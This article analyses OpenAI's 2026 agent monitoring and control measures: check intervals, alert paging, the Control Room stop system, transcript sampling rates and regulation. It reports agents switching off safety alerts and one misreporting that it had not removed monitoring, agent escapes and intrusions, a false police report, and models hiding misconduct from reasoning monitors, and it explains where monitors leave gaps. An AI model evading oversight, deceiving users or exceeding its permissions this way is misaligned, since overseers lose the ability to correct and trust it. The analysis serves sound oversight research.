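The March system reviewed each conversation within 30 minutes of its completion, so an act in the first minute of a six-hour task could go unreviewed for nearly six and a half hours. The October system checks frontier training and Codex traffic more often, at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI is moving towards checking both at least every 30 minutes, which would limit the time between checks even when a task is still running.

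High-priority alerts at OpenAI usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. The company pages staff around the clock only for frontier training, because there are too many false alarms to do so for everything. It pages staff about other traffic only during working hours, and does not page them about internal Codex traffic.

Software monitors all Codex traffic, but a serious alert doesn't page anyone. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

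### Putting the times into the inequality

Suppose frontier training has both 30-minute checks and the planned automatic pause. In the worst case, an agent does something dangerous just after a check. The next check comes 30 minutes later, the alert takes another 15 minutes to reach staff, and the work has to stop after the alert goes unanswered for 30 more.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a system the company announced on 9 November 2026, reports that the last step, stopping model output after a decision to intervene, takes at most 35 seconds. The whole response therefore takes about 76 minutes, so it can prevent only harm that takes longer than that to develop.

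In July the agents needed 32 hours from their first internet access to their first break-in at another company, so a 76-minute response would have been fast enough. If a faster group needed only an hour, the tolerable gap between checks would be a little over 14 minutes, and half-hourly checks would be too infrequent. If an agent can send a stolen password to a stranger in ten seconds, the tolerable gap is negative, and no schedule of later checks can prevent the leak.

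Even the 76 minutes is optimistic, because it is based on the usual time for an alert to arrive, fifteen minutes, and the inequality requires the worst case. The fifteen minutes may also be counted from the first automatic alert, in which case the reviewing model's reading time must be added.

The automatic pause would matter most at night and at weekends. If an alert about ordinary agent traffic arrived at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff who deal with such alerts returned at 9 a.m. on Monday, the alert would wait 63 hours, nearly twice as long as the July agents took to reach their first victim. An automatic pause would cut the wait to half an hour, if OpenAI applies the pause to this traffic too.

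The September escape is the only published test of these times on a live case, and a person was reviewing it within 18 minutes. Business Today reports that the training run continued while staff investigated. If the model had needed an hour to do damage, staff would have had 42 minutes left to decide and stop it, but ten minutes would have been too short for them to intervene, even though their response was fast by almost any recent industry standard.

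OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning after that incident. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. An agent that must first find a way out of a sealed network needs longer to harm anyone outside, although the response to it is no faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more heavily on such containment during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave.

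### What a stop command can stop

Control Room gives each research job an identification number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the check sits in this software because the researchers' own code is scattered across many projects and changes often. The 35-second delay in stopping a job comes from storing permissions briefly so that the system can handle the volume of requests.

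Control Room is "fail-closed": if it fails or an attacker disables it, all requests are denied until it recovers. This is a strong and unusual fallback because a fault in the safety system immediately disrupts the company's work. Thousands of jobs would stop, so a failure would be unlikely to go unnoticed for long. When OpenAI announced the system, this mode applied to frontier research but not yet to other work.

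The same can't be assumed of the monitors. As OpenAI describes it, Control Room checks whether someone or something has stopped a job. If a job's monitor crashed and stopped sending alerts, that check wouldn't cause Control Room to refuse the job's requests. If each monitor sent Control Room a regular heartbeat, Control Room could automatically withdraw a job's permission when the heartbeat from its monitor stopped.

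Stopping the model doesn't stop everything it has started, either. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may keep running after it loses access to the model. For example, a program that an agent had already started could keep copying files. A large group of agents could also do a lot in 35 seconds. In a hypothetical case, 1,200 agents that each acted every five seconds could take about 8,400 actions before the last one stopped.

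OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistaken.

### Agents that edit the monitoring software

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring while editing software for employees. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes what happened.

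On 3 October, an employee told an agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. On 6 October, another agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then told the user that it hadn't. Neither incident affected outside parties. OpenAI is assessing whether the cases indicate a wider tendency to evade monitoring, and says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

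The first case could be a clumsy reading of an instruction, since the employee had asked for no messages and an alert is a message. The removal on 6 October may not have been deliberate, because a human programmer could also lose a monitoring component while moving a program. The false statement afterwards is harder to explain as a mistake, although language models also make false claims about their work even when there is nothing to hide.

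When designing a monitor, whether an agent has permission to change it matters more than why the agent might do so. If an agent can edit the software that watches it, the same fault could make the agent misbehave and disable the monitor, which is a common-cause failure. The coverage figure may not fall if the company calculates it from a list of systems that are supposed to be monitored. The remedy from the power grid would work in both cases. A system that the agents can't edit would send a test alert through the whole chain at short intervals, and the company would treat a missing alert as an emergency.

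Laboratories often build monitors from their own models, so a monitor may share the faults of the model whose transcripts it reads. It might fail to recognise a kind of misconduct it is prone to itself or, worse, recognise it and not report it.

An older or smaller monitor reduces that risk but catches less. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on its sister models, Terra and Luna. Part of this advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol, so the true difference between the models is uncertain. Running several different models over the same transcript would keep some of the benefit of each but cost more.

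### Reading one transcript in 500

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also relies on review after the fact, according to its August 2026 risk report. For some of its traffic, it reviews a sample of 0.2% of transcripts.

If each transcript has a 0.2% chance of being sampled for review and an agent produces ten bad ones, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2%. It takes 347 bad transcripts to raise that chance to 50%, and with 700 there is still about a one-in-four chance that none will be sampled. The chance of detection is lower than these figures if the reviewer fails to recognise some of the bad transcripts it reads.

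A 5% sample like OpenAI's would include at least one of ten bad transcripts 40% of the time, about twenty times as often as a 0.2% sample. That ratio doesn't measure how much better OpenAI's monitoring is, because its sample is a second check on traffic that the probes have already screened. A laboratory could also reasonably sample low-risk traffic very thinly if other controls prevented serious harm there. But a 0.2% sample can't be the main protection against a rare act with grave consequences.

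Reading a small sample of transcripts can still reveal agents' habits. A 0.2% sample of ten million transcripts contains 20,000. If one transcript in 1,000 shows an agent misleading its user about finished work, the sample will include about 20 examples, enough to notice the problem and start correcting it. Counting all ten million transcripts as monitored would overstate coverage, because only the sample is read.

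### Checking before the act or after it

Some actions cause harm immediately. On 18 July 2026, an AI agent made a false police report that was not discovered until 28 September, 72 days later. An alert within 15 minutes might have let someone correct the report before officers had spent much time on it, but preventing the report would have required a check before the agent sent it.

Checking every action before it runs mainly adds waiting time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for monitoring at about 20% during development, but a laboratory that already has a model read every transcript afterwards does most of that computing anyway. If an agent takes 2,000 actions on a task and each check lasts five seconds (invented figures), the task takes nearly three hours longer.

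False alarms are a bigger difficulty. If the checker wrongly blocks one action in 1,000, the same task stops twice for no reason. Any false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but when actions are checked before they run, it also stops someone's work. People who are interrupted needlessly twice per task will look for a way to turn the checker off.

A laboratory can avoid much of this by checking actions before they run only where the damage would be quick or permanent, as when an agent contacts an outside system, deletes data or changes permissions. If those are 1% of the actions, each task has 20 checks, which take 100 seconds in total, and there is one needless stop in every 50 tasks. The other actions can be reviewed later. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and the list will have gaps.

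Checking actions one at a time can also miss problems, because each step of a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result no one would have approved. The checker therefore needs the history as well as the next action, which makes each check slower.

After pausing internal use of one long-running model, OpenAI introduced a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user then decides whether to let the model continue. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

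The user is a convenient judge because they know the task and are already there, but they also want it finished, like the Citigroup trader who could dismiss a warning without reading all of it. OpenAI published its account of this monitor, which could interrupt an employee's session, on 20 July, the day it linked its own agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Its hacking tests, however, ran with no misalignment monitor.

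#### The risk of teaching models to hide

OpenAI gives another reason for reviewing training runs after the fact. In earlier research, it lowered models' rewards when their reasoning revealed misconduct. Some models kept misbehaving but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. So when a monitor flags something during training now, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data.

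The argument is good for training, and blocking could plausibly create the same incentive. If a blocked agent fails its task and receives less reward, training will favour agents whose plans the monitor doesn't recognise. The argument is much weaker for finished models used within the company, because they don't learn from being blocked unless their transcripts later become training data.

It also doesn't remove the pressure entirely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks the monitors' flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change a run. If engineers keep adjusting a run until flags become rare, the model may misbehave less, or its misbehavior may just be less visible. OpenAI also says that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. A monitor that depends on that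 reasoning could detect a smaller share of misbehavior in a newer model, even with its coverage still at 100%.

#### Customers' privacy

Monitoring a customer's agent raises different objections. OpenAI applies a version of its monitor to outside use of models that pass its critical threshold for cybersecurity, when those models use tools. The company's human reviewers do not routinely see flagged cases. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation for the user to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff.

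This protects confidential work, but it leaves the decision with the person who may have asked for the harmful act. Coverage is also narrower, because the monitor handles tool requests through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but not another, and it may have less context where the company has promised to keep no data. Pausing has an advantage over human review here because a program can stop a conversation without any employee reading it. However, a false alarm interrupts a customer who has done nothing wrong.

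### What developers have to do

No law or commitment discussed here tells an AI developer what share of its agents' activity it must monitor.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from systems in critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from development, and to report serious incidents. A developer could hardly do this well without monitoring its agents, but the article doesn't specify what percentage of their activity must be monitored or how long a gap in monitoring may last. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's practices for models under the Act. OpenAI also has an older framework that goes beyond the law in places.

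California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers choose their own methods, but the law penalises them if they don't follow their published frameworks. If a company's framework stated what share of agent activity it monitors, that figure could become binding, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave it out.

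OpenAI's own rules are more specific: every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. Since September 2026, the company has also had a voluntary procedure for disclosing misconduct by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports, sets out this procedure. Such disclosure is valuable, but a company can report only the misconduct it has found, so the procedure works least well where monitoring is missing.

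The nearest thing to a coverage standard is a proposal in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which sets out six claims for independent evaluators to test from inside a laboratory. The first is that monitors are running "across all internal deployment contexts". The next two are that the monitors would detect agents operating without authorisation inside the company, and that the monitors can be trusted.

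"All" is a better standard than 99.9% in one respect, because an evaluator testing for it must look for systems missing from the company's list. A percentage can be correct for the list and still omit a hacking test. "All" is also harder to meet, since researchers start new projects every week and some would have to stop until their monitoring was ready. Control Room might make that feasible, because a job without permission gets no output from the model.

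Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping the details private, since a model could learn from public text which systems its developer doesn't watch. This justifies withholding the list of exclusions, but not the total, the longest gap or the detection rate. METR and Redwood's exercise followed roughly this division. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of findings and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators were not allowed to disclose the redacted material on their own.
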